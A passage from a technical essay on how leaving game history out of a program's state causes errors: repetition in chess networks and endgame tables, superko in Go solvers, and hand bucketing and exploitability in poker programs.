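| 62 | Rb2 Kd6 | Ra1 Ke7 |
| 63 | Rb1 Kd7 | Ra2 Kd7 |
| 64 | Ra1 Ke7 | Ra1 Ke7 |

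Both games arrive at the same FEN string, counters included:

`8/4k3/8/8/8/4K3/8/R7 w - - 8 65`

White now plays Ra2. In the first game the resulting position is new, and White can go on to win. In the second game it has already occurred after moves 61 and 63, so Black can claim a draw. If a win scores 1 and a draw ½, the same move from the same string is worth 1 in the first game and ½ in the second.

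White can avoid the problem by playing Ra6, which keeps the win in both games. Because the two histories before move 65 share this best move and its value, merging them is safe for a player that chooses Ra6. The positions after Ra2 can't be merged safely because their values differ. As with the two doors, the merged position gets the wrong value, which causes the wrong choice one step earlier.

Returning to a position takes at least four single moves, so a clock reading below 8 rules out a third occurrence. The clock reads 9 after Ra2, which is compatible with either history.

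### DeepMind's searchless network

Chess engines normally examine many continuations before they choose a move. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2024) tested how well a neural network could predict the result of that search directly. They extracted the positions from 10 million human games on Lichess and removed duplicates. They used Stockfish 16, the leading engine at the time, to evaluate every legal move in every position for 50 milliseconds each, which produced 15.3 billion labels from about 530 million positions.

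Stockfish scores a position in hundredths of a pawn. Ruoss and colleagues converted each score to a winning chance,

win % = 100 / (1 + e^(−0.00368 × score)),

so that an advantage of one pawn counts as 59 per cent. They divided the scale into 128 equal bins and trained transformers with up to 270 million parameters to predict the right bin from the FEN string and a move. To play, the program evaluates each legal move once and picks the one with the highest expected percentage.

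The largest network reached a Lichess blitz rating of 2895 against humans and 2299 against bots. In Elo-style ratings like these, a 200-point lead predicts a score of about 75%. Ruoss and colleagues call the first figure grandmaster level. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski avoid that label for this line of work in *Beyond Search-Imitation* (2026), because online ratings run well above over-the-board ratings and nobody has tested these networks at slow time controls.

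Ruoss and colleagues acknowledge that the FEN input makes the game non-Markovian. The labels also leave out the game's history, because Stockfish evaluated each position separately. Its search could find a repetition among the moves it was considering, but not one that had begun earlier in the game. Ra2 would therefore get a winning label in both games above, and a network that fitted every label perfectly would still rate the drawing move as a win.

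Fixing this would require changing both the input and the labels. If the input included a repetition count but the labels didn't depend on it, the network would learn to disregard the count. If only the labels depended on history, the same string could have two different labels, and the network would learn their average. For a winning move that completes a third occurrence in one case out of a hundred, that average is 99.5 per cent, so the risk of repetition would have little effect on whether the move is played.

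The tests on single positions could not expose the fault either. They measured how often the network chose Stockfish's move, how well it ranked the alternatives and how many puzzles it solved. The largest network solved 95.4 per cent of 10,000 puzzles, but each puzzle starts from a given board with no game history. Such scores can also be a poor guide to playing strength for other reasons. When Miłosz and colleagues trained a different searchless network directly on puzzle solutions, its accuracy on new puzzles rose from 93.9 to 96.8 per cent, but its playing strength fell by 258 points. They attribute the fall to training on positions unlike those the network reaches in its own games.

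### A patch that looks one move ahead

Ruoss and colleagues dealt with repetition outside the network. Before each move, their program checks whether any candidate move would repeat a position for the third time, and sets that move's winning chance to 50 per cent. In the second game above, Ra2's winning chance drops to 50 per cent, so the program picks another winning move.

The patch works there because White has other ways to win. Suppose instead that the only winning move leads to a position that has already occurred twice. The patch correctly marks the move as a draw, but by then White can no longer force a win. White needed to play differently after an earlier occurrence, when the patch had nothing to correct. The patch assigns 50 per cent only to the move under consideration, and there is no search to apply that value to the decisions that led there.

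The opponent can also complete the repetition. A losing player may give check repeatedly until the position occurs for the third time, and testing only the network's own next move for repetition does not catch this. Ruoss and colleagues say their agents still cannot plan ahead to reduce the risk of a forced repetition.

*Latent Planning via Embedding Arithmetic* (2025) reports the same weakness in SOLIS, a later searchless model that also ignores move history. In one published game, SOLIS reached a winning position against Stockfish and then allowed a draw by repetition. One game is not enough to tell how often this happens.

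### Forced mates: a different fault

DeepMind's network had another weakness in positions where it was already winning. When Stockfish finds a forced mate, it reports the number of moves to mate instead of a score. Ruoss and colleagues labelled all of these positions 100 per cent, however long the mate took. Their formula also puts any advantage above about 13 pawns in the same top bin, even without a forced mate.

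The labels therefore do not train the network to prefer a quick mate to a slow one. In one game against a human, it chose a mate in five over a mate in three. On the next move it might switch to another winning plan, and the longer it takes to finish, the more chances it has to make a mistake. To prevent this, when the program's five best moves all score above 99 per cent and Stockfish agrees, the program plays Stockfish's choice among them.

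This fault lies in the training target, which omits the distance to mate, rather than in the state. The current position is enough to work out that distance, so a network given the full game history would behave the same way if it learned from the same labels. One alternative is to make earlier wins worth more. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (Braun, 2026) does this by discounting results slightly for each move still to be played, but whether this helps is unresolved. Both faults can still occur in the same game, because a program that chooses arbitrarily among equally rated winning moves has more chances to repeat a position.

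Ruoss and colleagues suggest three explanations for the gap of almost 600 points between the network's two ratings, none of which involves repetition. The first is that humans tend to resign lost positions while bots play on, which gives the network's indecision about forced mates more time to affect the result. The second is that humans and bots on Lichess form largely separate pools whose ratings may not be comparable. The third is that bots may punish the network's occasional tactical errors more severely than humans do. They did not test these explanations against each other.

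### How often history changes the best move

The main defence of single-position networks is that history seldom matters to the choice of move. *Learning to play the Chess Variant Crazyhouse above World Champion Level* (2019) makes this argument for CrazyAra, a program for a variant in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. CrazyAra's designers removed the seven earlier boards that similar networks receive because, in theory, the best move does not depend on them. This made the network smaller and let it analyse a position without the game's earlier moves. They kept a count of how often the current position had occurred, and they note that converting their input to FEN loses this count.

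Theory supports much of this defence. *New Approaches to Strategic Thinking in Dynamic Games* shows that the result of chess under perfect play is the same with or without the repetition rules. A sequence that returns to an earlier position contains no capture or pawn move, so it only adds to the fifty-move count. If a player can win after returning to the position, the same plan would have won the first time, with more moves left before the fifty-move limit. A perfect player therefore never needs to repeat a position.

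That result concerns perfect play from the start of the game, so it does not apply to a fallible player who has already repeated a position twice. In the rook ending, White has a simple way to win throughout, and the only danger is that White fails to make progress.

*UniMaia* (2026) reports that threefold repetition ended 0.8 per cent of human games in a Lichess sample from March 2014 and 1.3 per cent in a later sample. These figures miss games in which a player avoided a repetition, sometimes by giving up an advantage. Against an opponent who wants a draw, a network without a record of the game might repeat positions more often than these players, who could remember earlier moves.

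Strong results from networks without history are also evidence that leaving it out does little harm. *CHSM8* (2026) rates recent chess networks against Stockfish and puts DeepMind's three searchless models between 2403 and 2584, well above its own three at 1837 to 1903. A network can clearly play well in most games without seeing repetition, but an average rating is weak evidence of how it plays in the few games where the opponent steers for one.

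### Networks that receive history

AlphaZero, DeepMind's earlier program that learned by playing itself, receives the seven previous boards as well as the current one. *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero* (2021) describes the input as a stack of 8 × 8 grids, or planes. Each board has 14 planes, of which 12 show the pieces and two record repetitions. Seven more planes cover the side to move, castling rights and move counters. A history of h boards therefore takes 14h + 7 planes, or 119 for AlphaZero's eight boards.

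Leela Chess Zero, an open-source successor, follows a similar scheme. *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model* (Monroe, 2024) describes an input with eight boards, a repetition flag for each, and the number of moves since the last irreversible move. Braun's program uses 52 planes, including the origin and destination of the last eight moves.

| Network | Earlier play in the input | Record of repetitions | Move clock |
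|---|---|---|---|
| DeepMind's searchless network | None | None | Yes |
| CrazyAra | None | Count for the current position | Yes |
| AlphaZero | Seven boards | Count for each board | Yes |
| Leela's transformer | Seven boards | Flag for each board | Yes |
| Braun's program | Eight moves | Two flags for the current position | Yes |

Eight boards are just enough for the rook example. When White considers Ra2 at move 65, the position it would create has already occurred three and seven single moves ago, so both boards are in the input. If the players take six single moves to return to the position instead of four, the older occurrence falls outside the window, but the flag on the more recent one still shows that it was a repeat. If they take ten, neither occurrence is in the window. A program that evaluates the position after each candidate move can avoid this limit, because a repetition count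 attached to that position covers the whole game.

It is hard to tell how much strength a network gains from seeing earlier positions. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) rates a newer Leela network at 2374 when it picks a move in a single pass, compared with 2299 for DeepMind's largest network. The two also differ in architecture and training data, so the 75-point gap cannot be credited to history. In initial experiments, adding repetition flags, castling rights, the side to move and the move clock did not noticeably change performance. But the networks in those experiments already received seven earlier boards, which show the shortest repetitions without any flags.

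Monroe and colleagues isolated the effect of history on a different task, predicting the moves that people play. Accuracy rose from 54.0 per cent with the current board alone to 55.4 per cent with seven earlier boards added, and 31 earlier boards brought no further gain. Most of the improvement was for low-rated players. The researchers suggest that earlier moves carry information about the player, which would help with prediction even when history does not affect the best move.

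Braun's program trained for two and a half days on one machine with eight graphics processors and reached a benchmark rating of 3251 with 100,000 searches per move. Different move orders often lead to the same board, so Braun tried to save work by storing such positions once and sharing their evaluations. Respecting the full state limited this sharing. To keep the rules of the game intact, two positions could share an entry only if they also agreed on castling rights, en passant, the halfmove clock and the relevant repetition history.

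Most of the apparent matches then disappeared. For example, a knight move followed by a pawn move leaves the clock at zero, but the same moves in the opposite order do not. Sharing avoided only 0.025 per cent of network evaluations at 1,000 searches per move and 0.177 per cent at 10,000, and the bookkeeping made the search more than 8 per cent slower. Braun measured this in self-play with an untrained network, and repeated analysis of similar positions might allow more reuse. Looser matching would find more duplicates, but it would also share stored results between histories with different legal outcomes. This danger is even greater in Go, where the rules forbid some repetitions.

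### Endgame tables and the fifty-move rule

The move clock can also be left out, even in systems that involve no learning. An endgame table lists every arrangement of a small number of pieces, with the result of perfect play. Programmers build it by working backwards from all the checkmates to the positions that lead to them. Older tables store the distance to mate, which is the number of moves the winner needs against the best defence. Their entries don't include the clock and ignore the fifty-move rule.

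Some of the wins in such a table take too long under the real rules. Two bishops normally beat a lone knight, but the stronger side may need as many as 66 moves to capture the knight, and the defender can claim a draw after 50. Other wins are short but begin too late. A mate in 14 takes 27 single moves, 14 by the winner and 13 by the defender. If 80 single moves have already passed without a capture or pawn move, and the mating line contains neither, the defender can claim a draw at 100, seven single moves before the mate.

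The table can also give the wrong move when a win is still available. Suppose the clock reads 90 and White has two plans. One mates in 8 moves without a capture, which takes 15 single moves and runs past the limit. The other captures a pawn on White's third move, which resets the clock when it would otherwise reach 95, and mates 12 moves later. The table ranks the first plan higher because its distance to mate is shorter, so White draws a game that the second plan would have won.

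A table with an entry for each clock reading would be up to a hundred times larger. The Syzygy tables, which Ronald de Man released in 2013, avoid this by storing a different distance: the number of single moves to the next capture or pawn move that preserves the win. A program adds this number to the current clock. If the total is no more than 100, the position is still won, though rounding in the tables can make the total off by one. In the example, the stored distance is 5, the total is 95, and the program takes the pawn. The tables also have a separate category, "cursed wins", for positions that would be won without the fifty-move rule.

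A winning player who follows these distances gets closer to the next capture or pawn move with every turn, and so does not repeat positions. But the tables do not include the moves played before the lookup. If the players have already shuffled their pieces back and forth, the recommended route can pass through a position that has occurred twice before, and the defender can claim a draw there.

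## Go under the repetition ban: an optimal line that fails

Some rules of Go forbid any move that repeats an earlier position, so the legal moves depend on the history of the game. In chess, a player can instead claim a draw when a position occurs for the third time. The repetition rules change the result of perfect play on at least one small Go board, but not in chess.

Go players take turns placing a stone on an empty point of a grid, or passing. Connected stones of one colour form a chain, and the empty points next to the chain are its liberties. A player who fills a chain's last liberty captures the chain and removes it from the board. At the end, each player scores a point for every stone they have on the board and every empty point that only their stones border.

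In Go, a ko is a position in which a player can capture a single stone and the opponent could then capture the capturing stone, restoring the previous board. Without a special rule, the two captures could alternate forever. The basic ko rule bans the immediate recapture. The broader positional superko rule bans placing a stone if doing so would recreate any earlier arrangement of the whole board. Passing is always legal, and two passes in a row end the game.

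Under superko, two games can therefore reach the same arrangement with different legal moves, because a capture that produces a new board in one game may restore an old board in the other. A window of recent boards does not always reveal this difference. Van der Werf and Winands report in *Solving Go for Rectangular Boards* (2009) that their program ran into a cycle of 38 single moves on a 1×12 board. An input of eight boards, like AlphaZero's in chess, would be too short to cover that cycle.

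The difference in value can be large. In the thesis *AI Techniques for the Game of Go* (2004), van der Werf gives an example in which the same four moves, played in two different orders, leave the same stones on the board. After one order, Black can go on to capture a white group and win by 17 points. After the other, the repetition ban blocks that plan and Black loses by 3. (The example uses situational superko, which bans a repeat only if the same player is to move.)

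### A result reused on the wrong path

Game programs store the result of each position they analyse in a transposition table, so they can look it up instead of repeating the analysis if the search reaches that position by another route. The table usually identifies a position by the current board and the player to move, so it is a state abstraction that merges every history leading to that position. When a result depends on the history, the program can store it on one path and reuse it on another where it is false, which is known as the graph-history interaction problem.

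*The Graph-History Interaction* (Campbell, 1985) illustrates the problem with a king walk in a chess endgame. The program scores any repetition within its search as a draw. It first moves White's king to b5, then to a6. Returning to b5 would repeat a position, and White has nothing better, so the program stores a draw for the position with the king on a6. It then reaches the same position through a5. On this route, moving to b5 would not repeat a position, and White could win by continuing to c6. The program reuses the stored draw and misses the win, although it searches deeply enough to find it.

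A program can prevent this error by not storing draw scores from inside a cycle. Errors are harder to prevent when the search takes the route without the repetition first, because it stores a value that is correct for that route but wrong when the search later arrives by the repeating route. Nothing in the stored entry distinguishes it from a safe one, and Campbell found no way to detect the error in programs that search depth-first.

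Most programmers accepted the risk. Campbell quotes Slate and Atkin, the programmers of Chess 4.5, as saying, "This effect is small and we decided to ignore it." Palay, who first described the problem, found it in 3 of 300 test positions and did not implement a fix. According to van der Werf and Winands, most Go programmers also leave out the history and accept rare errors. *A Local-Pattern Related Look-Up Table* (2022) explains the problem and excludes repetitions from its method.

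Go's repetition ban can cause errors that turn a loss into a win or a win into a loss. Kishimoto and Müller found such an error in their own solver (*A solution to the GHI problem for depth-first proof-number search*, 2005). Two boards, A and B, differ by a capture at one point, and a move there turns either board into the other. If A occurs first, White moves to B, Black may not move back, and White wins. If B occurs first, Black moves to A, White may not move back, and Black wins. The solver had stored a White win for A, which was false when it reached A through B.

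### Re-checking a stored proof

A proof that one player wins is a tree containing one chosen move wherever the winner is to play and every legal reply wherever the opponent is to play. Kishimoto and Müller (2004), in *A General Solution to the Graph History Interaction Problem*, store a code for the path along with each proof. When their program reaches the same position by another path, it replays the proof there, checking that the winner's moves are still legal and still answer every reply. If they do, it reuses the result; otherwise, it searches the position again. Replaying takes much less computation than a new search because the proof already supplies the winner's moves to try. The program skips the replay when the proof involved no repetition.

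The tests used 140 Go problems. In each, the program had to decide whether a player could make an eye, a protected empty point, in an enclosed area. With one search method, a version that ignored history solved 136 problems, but two of its proofs contained errors. With another method, it solved 132, and three proofs contained errors. Every final verdict was still correct, so comparing only the answers would not have revealed the errors. The version with re-checking caught 190 false entries with the first method and 4,174 with the second. It examined 1.5 per cent fewer positions with the first method and 2.5 per cent more with the second. Errors were more common in checkers, where 18 of the 144 solutions found by the first method contained false disproofs when the program ignored history.

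### Where the published line breaks

The next comparison uses exact search instead of learning, to separate the effects of the state and the rules from training error. A solver proves the value of a starting board under given rules, so too little data or a poorly trained network cannot explain a difference between two solvers' values.

Van der Werf's solver, MIGOS, avoids most of the history problem by using different rules. It applies the basic ko rule, lets a pass lift the ko ban, and scores a repeated position instead of making it illegal. The program then needs only the board and a few extra facts, such as whose turn it is, how many passes were just played and whether the last play was a ko capture. With some precautions for long cycles, this information forms a Markov state under MIGOS's rules, but not under superko. When an earlier version kept separate entries for separate histories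 to handle situational superko, the time to solve the 4×4 board rose from 3.3 seconds to 1.1 hours.

On the 4×7 board, van der Werf and Winands found that Black can capture everything and win by all 28 points, and they published a 31-move line with best play by both sides. Kharma and Schintke (2026), in *Solving Go under Positional Superko*, then solved the same board under superko with a program called Sanko. They proved that Black wins if White receives 11.5 bonus points and that White wins with 12.5, so Black's margin is 12. Sanko includes a small learned model, but it is used only to choose which positions to search first and does not affect the values.

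To find the cause, Kharma and Schintke replayed the published line under superko. Every move was legal and Black still won by 28 points, so the replay alone showed no fault. They then solved positions along the line, working backwards from its end. After White's 26th move Black can still win the whole board, but after Black's 25th move White has a way to prevent this.

In the published line, White plays A2 here (columns are lettered from the left and rows numbered from the bottom). If White plays G2 or C1 instead, Black wins by only 3. Every other White move still loses all 28 points.

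After G2, Black's natural attack is to play B1. White replies at C1, Black plays A2, and White captures the stone on B1 by playing A1. Black needs to recapture at B1, but this would repeat the position from before White's capture. In an ordinary ko fight, Black would make a threat elsewhere, wait for White to answer, and then recapture on a changed board. Here, every Black move that changes the board reduces Black's own group to a single liberty, so Black has to pass. White passes too, and the game ends.

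| After White's capture at A1 | MIGOS's rules | Positional superko |
|---|---|---|
| Black recaptures immediately | Forbidden | Forbidden |
| Black recaptures after a pass | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Passes needed to end the game | Three | Two |
| Result | Black recaptures and goes on to win all 28 points | White's group survives |

Black does better to answer G2 with A2. This leads to a seki, a standoff in which neither player can attack without losing their own stones, and Black wins 15 to 12 with one point neutral. A Black player who follows the published line therefore wins by 3 points against a White player who finds G2, but could have won by 12 by leaving the line earlier.

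Neither search was wrong; the two programs solved slightly different games, whose rules differ on whether passing lifts a ko ban and on when the game ends. MIGOS also counts some stones with a single liberty as dead, but White could still prevent a full-board loss when Kharma and Schintke added this convention to superko. It would be a mistake to use 28 as the value of a superko game, for which it is only a proxy. This mistake is easy to make because rule sets with the same name can have different repetition rules. The Chinese rules as written ban any repeated board position. According to the rules guide for the Go program KataGo, Chinese tournaments normally use a simple ko rule, while the online server OGS uses positional superko in what it calls Chinese rules.

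Van der Werf and Winands were partly aware of this danger. They note that on the 3×7 board, two choices for Black's 31st move would let White survive by the same trick if two passes ended the game. Black has another move that avoids the trick, so the board is worth 21 points under either set of rules. As in the rook ending, leaving out the history gives certain moves the wrong value but doesn't change the value of best play.

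### When a stored win survives

Sanko can also run with the full history, reusing a result only when both the position and the set of earlier boards are identical. Kharma and Schintke did this on the 3×7 board. The search took 664 billion expansions, each one visit to a position to generate and compare its moves. The normal version of Sanko took 112 million, about 6,000 times fewer, and proved the same value.

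The saving comes from a theorem about when a proof remains valid on a new path. The main condition is that the winner never has to create a board that has already occurred on that path. If the proof requires Black to create board Q and the new path has already passed through Q, Black's move is illegal and the proof may fail. If the path has instead passed through a board that only White would create, White loses an option and Black still wins. The solver therefore has to compare the path only with the boards the winner must create.

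The theorem has two further conditions. First, if an opponent's move was illegal on the old path because it would have repeated a board, that board must also have occurred on the new path. Otherwise the opponent gains a reply that the proof does not cover. Second, the winner must have lost no stones, on the new path, at any point of the territory that the proof relies on. This condition is needed because Sanko stops searching early when it recognises an area that the winner can hold, but holding it may require capturing stones that the opponent places there. Such a capture can repeat an earlier board only if one of the winner's stones had been captured on the same point.

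Sanko stores a compact summary of the boards in a proof instead of every board. Checking against this summary can produce false clashes but never misses a real one, so Sanko sometimes repeats work but does not reuse an unsafe result. The check takes longer for longer paths, whereas Kishimoto and Müller's replay takes longer for larger proofs. If a proof depends on an opponent's move having been illegal, Sanko reuses it only when the set of earlier boards is identical.

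This is a much looser match than the full agreement Braun required in chess. Sanko can merge histories that differ in their legal moves, as long as the difference cannot overturn the stored win. *Expected Work Search* (Randall, Müller and colleagues, 2024) was the first to solve the 5×5 board under positional superko, taking 5.25 hours with six processes. Sanko took 16 minutes with six threads. Part of the speedup comes from faster hardware.

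The theorem helps less where captures and recaptures dominate the game. On a board of 12 points in a row, almost every proof depends on its path. One of Sanko's searches on this board made 1.53 billion expansions but reached only 163,000 distinct positions, an average of about 9,400 expansions per position.

On the same board, history can matter to moves that players would normally dismiss. Filling one's own eye is never useful under the basic ko rule, so solvers often skip such moves. With 1.5 bonus points for White, Sanko could not prove a win for either side when it skipped them, but the full search found that Black wins. One of Black's winning moves fills an eye and lets White capture three stones, changing which positions can recur later.

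### Thirty boards that agree

MIGOS produced exact values for 32 boards with at least four points. Superko gives the same value on 30 of them. The exceptions are 4×7 and 2×2, where under MIGOS's rules either player can force a repeating cycle and a tie. A tester who worked upwards from the smallest boards would find the 2×2 exception, then see agreement on every other board up to 27 points, and could reasonably but wrongly conclude that the repetition rule matters only on trivial boards.

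Random sampling is not much safer. A tester who picks ten of the 32 boards has a 47 per cent chance of missing both exceptions. If the tester already knows about 2×2 and picks ten of the other 31, the chance of missing 4×7 is 68 per cent. An agreement rate of 94 per cent also does not measure the size of the errors, and on 4×7 the error is 16 points out of 28. Even a tester who played out games on the right board would need an opponent that found G2 or C1 at the right moment to expose the error.

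Kharma and Schintke directly measured how often a false reuse changes an answer. They made Sanko accept 62,260 stored proofs that it should have rejected because they came from the wrong history. None changed a final result, so the chance that a single error does so is below about 1 in 20,000, with 95 per cent confidence. This partly supports the programmers who called the effect small. However, the experiment introduced only a few errors per search, while a solver that ignored history could make them at every opportunity. Sanko's largest search consulted its table 70 trillion times.

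A targeted check can take far less computing time than a large sample. Kharma and Schintke started with a line that was optimal under one set of rules and looked for the last point at which it stopped being optimal under the other. Their program can repeat the whole chain of proofs, including the refutation at G2, in under twenty seconds.

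## Poker with grouped hands: equilibria that lose in the real game

Poker players never see the whole state, because the opponent's cards are face down. Programs for the larger versions of the game lose further information because the full game has too many hands to solve. They sort hands into groups, called buckets, and treat all the hands in a bucket alike. Programmers choose the buckets and can change them, unlike the rules that hide the opponent's cards.

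The standard test game is heads-up (two-player) Texas hold'em. Each player receives two private cards, and the dealer turns up five shared cards, first three at once (the flop), then a fourth (the turn) and a fifth (the river). The players bet before the flop and again after the flop, turn and river. In limit hold'em the rules fix the size of every bet, while in no-limit hold'em a player can bet any amount up to all their chips.

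### Equilibrium and exploitability

An information set is a group of game states that a player cannot tell apart. A player with two aces before the flop is in the same information set whatever the opponent holds. A strategy gives the probability of each action in each information set. Good poker strategies are partly random, since a player who bet only with strong hands would reveal their strength by betting.

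Two strategies form a Nash equilibrium if neither player can gain by changing strategy alone. When one player wins exactly what the other loses, an equilibrium strategy also guarantees an average result of at least v, the value of the game, against any opponent. The exploitability of a strategy σ is the distance between v and its worst result:

exploitability(σ) = v − min u(σ, σ′),

where u(σ, σ′) is what σ wins on average against σ′, and the minimum runs over every strategy σ′ the opponent could use.

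Researchers usually state it in thousandths of a big blind per game (mbb). The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand, and the small blind is half its size. A player who always folds loses 1,000 mbb as the big blind and 500 as the small blind, so the average loss is 750.

### Group, solve, play

Ganzfried, Sandholm and Waugh (2012), in *Strategy Purification and Thresholding*, describe the usual three-step method for building a poker program. First, an algorithm shrinks the game by grouping similar hands into buckets. A common measure of similarity is expected hand strength, the average chance of beating a random opposing hand once all the shared cards are out. Second, a solver finds a near-equilibrium of the smaller game. Third, the program plays the full game by looking up the bucket for its hand and choosing actions with that bucket's probabilities.

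The most common solver is counterfactual regret minimization (CFR). It makes two strategies play each other many times, and after each round it shifts probability towards the actions that would have done better. The average of these strategies approaches an equilibrium of the small game. The solver can therefore push exploitability in the small game almost to zero, but this is a proxy for exploitability in the full game.

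### Three cards, two of them merged

Kuhn poker is small enough to check by hand. Each of the two players puts in one chip and gets one card from a deck of a jack, a queen and a king. The first player checks or bets one chip. After a check, the second player can also check, which ends the betting, or bet one chip. A player facing a bet folds or calls. If neither folds, the higher card wins. Under best play, the second player wins 1/18 of a chip per hand on average. The second player always bets or calls with a king, bluffs with a jack a third of the time after a check, and calls a bet with a queen a third of the time.

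Now merge the second player's jack and queen into one bucket, "low". A king still always bets and calls. Let c be the probability that a low hand calls a bet, and b the probability that it bets after a check. Programs normally bucket both players' hands, so suppose the small game merges the first player's jack and queen too. The first player then averages −(1 + c)/2 by betting a low hand and −(1 + b)/2 by checking it and folding to a bet. (Checking and then calling is never better.) A king earns 1 + c if it bets and 1 + b if it checks. Low hands are twice as common as kings, so a first player who chooses best averages

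(max(b, c) − min(b, c)) / 3.

This is zero whenever b = c, so every strategy that bets and calls with the same probability t is an equilibrium strategy of the small game. These strategies range from t = 0, where the player bets and calls only with a king, to t = 1, where the player always bets and calls.

In the full game the first player can tell a jack from a queen, and the choice of t matters.

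| First player's card | Best reply | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| Jack | Bluff if t is below ⅓, otherwise check and fold | The larger of −(1 + 3t)/2 and −1 |
| Queen | Check, then fold if t is below ⅓ and call if it is above | The larger of −t and −(1 − t)/2 |
| King | Bet | 1 + t |

The average over the three cards is |3t − 1|/6. Since the second player should have won 1/18, the exploitability of the strategy is 1/18 + |3t − 1|/6. It is 1/18 at t = ⅓, 4/18 at t = 0 and 7/18 at t = 1, although the solver's objective does not distinguish between these strategies.

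Suppose the programmer now gives the second player all three cards but leaves the first player's queen and jack merged. In the solver's equilibrium, the second player bluffs with a jack two-thirds of the time, twice as often as in the real game. Bluffs succeed more often because an opponent who can't tell queens from jacks can't call with queens without also calling with jacks. The solver predicts that the second player will win 1/9 per hand, but a real opponent calls with queens, folds jacks and wins 1/18 per hand.

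| Second player's cards | Opponent's cards in the small game | Predicted winnings | Winnings against the best opponent | Exploitability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merged | Merged | 0 | 0 to −6/18, depending on t | 1/18 to 7/18 |
| Merged | Separate | 0 | 0 | 1/18 |
| Separate | Merged | 2/18 | −1/18 | 2/18 |
| Separate | Separate | 1/18 | 1/18 | 0 |

The third strategy comes from a finer abstraction than the first, yet it is more exploitable than the first with t = ⅓. Waugh and colleagues discovered such abstraction pathologies in 2009. Johanson, Waugh and colleagues recount in *Accelerating Best Response Calculation in Large Extensive Games* that some refinements made strategies much more exploitable in a toy poker game.

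### Why an opponent raises the cost of merging

Kroer and Sandholm (2018) point out in *Imperfect-Recall Abstractions with Bounds in Games* that pathologies of this kind cannot occur with a single agent. In a fixed environment, a finer φ only adds policies to choose from, so the best available policy cannot get worse, though a bootstrapped learner may still fail to find that policy, as with the merged doors. In a game, the solver also needs a model of the opponent. If that model merges the opponent's hands, a better-informed player learns to exploit weaknesses that a real opponent doesn't have.

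An opponent can also steer play toward merged histories. In a fixed environment, each merged history occurs with a fixed frequency, and a rare one adds little to the average loss. In Kuhn poker, the strategy with t = 0 wins the full 1/18 per hand against a first player who sticks to equilibrium play, but it loses 1/6 per hand to one who has worked out the strategy and bluffs with every jack. The safest merged strategy, with t = ⅓, only breaks even against the equilibrium player. A match against a fixed opponent, even one who plays an equilibrium strategy, would therefore rank the two strategies in the wrong order for anyone worried about the worst case.

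### Exploitability in full-size hold'em

Limit hold'em has 9.17 × 10¹⁷ game states, and finding the best reply to a program seemed to require visiting every one, which would take ten years at three billion states per second. In 2011 Johanson and colleagues cut the work to 76 processor-days. Their method goes through the game's public events, which are the bets and shared cards. At each point it calculates the probabilities of the opponent's possible hands once and reuses them for every hand the player could hold, up to 1,326 in all.

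They measured programs from the 2010 Annual Computer Poker Competition. For comparison, strong professionals aim to win at least 50 mbb per game.

| Program | Result against Rockhopper (mbb per game) | Exploitability (mbb per game) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean | −3 | 135 |
| GGValuta | −7 | 237 |
| Rockhopper | 0 | 300 |
| GS6 | −37 | 318 |
| PULPO | −9 | 399 |
| Littlerock | −77 | 422 |

Rockhopper ranked first in the competition and narrowly beat Hyperborean, which was less than half as exploitable. PULPO won the event for total winnings, although it was the second most exploitable program in the table. This was a reasonable trade because its designers had aimed for profit against weak opponents. Johanson and colleagues also think an opponent who did not know a program's strategy in advance would be unlikely to win the full amount measured by its exploitability.

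The results for pathologies were reassuring, since a larger abstraction gave a less exploitable strategy with each of four bucketing methods. But running the solver for longer could make a strategy worse. In one abstraction with ten buckets per round, exploitability in the full game fell to 277 mbb within about 45 minutes and then rose slowly to 305. Exploitability in the small game kept falling, so monitoring only that game would not have revealed the problem. This resembles overfitting in machine learning, where a model fits its training data ever more closely but gets worse on new data.

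When the researchers trained with incorrect payoffs that gave the winner of each hand a 4 per cent bonus, exploitability under the correct payoffs fell slightly, from 267 to 261 mbb. They suggest that the bonus may have masked some of the errors from the abstraction. If so, an error in the objective partly offset an error in the state, which is unusual.

No-limit programs fared much worse. Moravčík and colleagues, who built the no-limit program DeepStack, reported in 2017 that local best response beat four such programs by more than 3,000 mbb per game, about four times what a player loses by always folding. Local best response estimates which hands the program is likely to hold, then picks each action as if it would only check or call afterwards. A true best reply would win at least as much. No-limit programs also restrict the bet sizes they consider, so merged hands may not be the only cause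 of these losses.

### Rounding off the probabilities

If a solver fits its probabilities too closely to the small game, a simple response is to rely on them less. Ganzfried and colleagues tested two ways to do this. Thresholding removes every action whose probability is below a cutoff and rescales the remaining probabilities. Purification always plays the most likely action.

| Cutoff | GS6 (mbb per game) | Hyperborean (mbb per game) |
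|---|---|---|
| None | 464 | 235 |
| 0.05 | 326 | 244 |
| 0.15 | 318 | 259 |
| 0.25 | 335 | 278 |
| Purified | 350 | 437 |

Purification cut the exploitability of GS6 by about a quarter but nearly doubled that of Hyperborean. GS6 was least exploitable with a cutoff of 0.15, while every cutoff made Hyperborean more exploitable. Ganzfried and colleagues suggest that rounding removes noise from a coarse abstraction, but that too much rounding makes a player predictable and reveals the hidden cards. Only the second effect applies in the Kuhn example, where purifying the strategy with t = ⅓ turns it into the one with t = 0 and raises its exploitability from 1/18 to 4/18.

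Purification did better in actual matches. A purified program won the total-winnings event for no-limit hold'em in 2010 and beat an otherwise identical program that used a cutoff of 0.15 by 80 mbb per hand. Most entrants played fixed strategies and didn't try to exploit their opponents, so it lost little by being predictable.

### Training against an opponent who sees every card

In the Kuhn table, solving with the opponent's cards kept separate gives the least exploitable merged strategy. In general, if the solver leaves the opponent unabstracted, the equilibrium strategy is the least exploitable one that the player's buckets permit. Waugh and colleagues proved that, in this case, refining those buckets never increases exploitability. But an unabstracted opponent is hard to store, and would take 140 terabytes for limit hold'em.

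*Finding Optimal Abstract Strategies in Extensive-Form Games* (Johanson, Bard and colleagues, 2012) introduced a way around this called CFR-BR. One player uses buckets and learns by CFR. The other sees every card and plays a best reply to the first player's current strategy. The program can recompute the best reply whenever it is needed, so it does not have to store it. To save time, each round of training samples one set of early shared cards and computes exact best replies only for the part of the game that follows. The memory needed for the opponent drops to about one gigabyte.

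| Abstraction | CFR (mbb per game) | CFR-BR (mbb per game) |
|---|---|---|
| 10 buckets per round, earlier buckets remembered | 305 | 93 |
| 9,000 buckets, earlier buckets forgotten | 289 | 61 |
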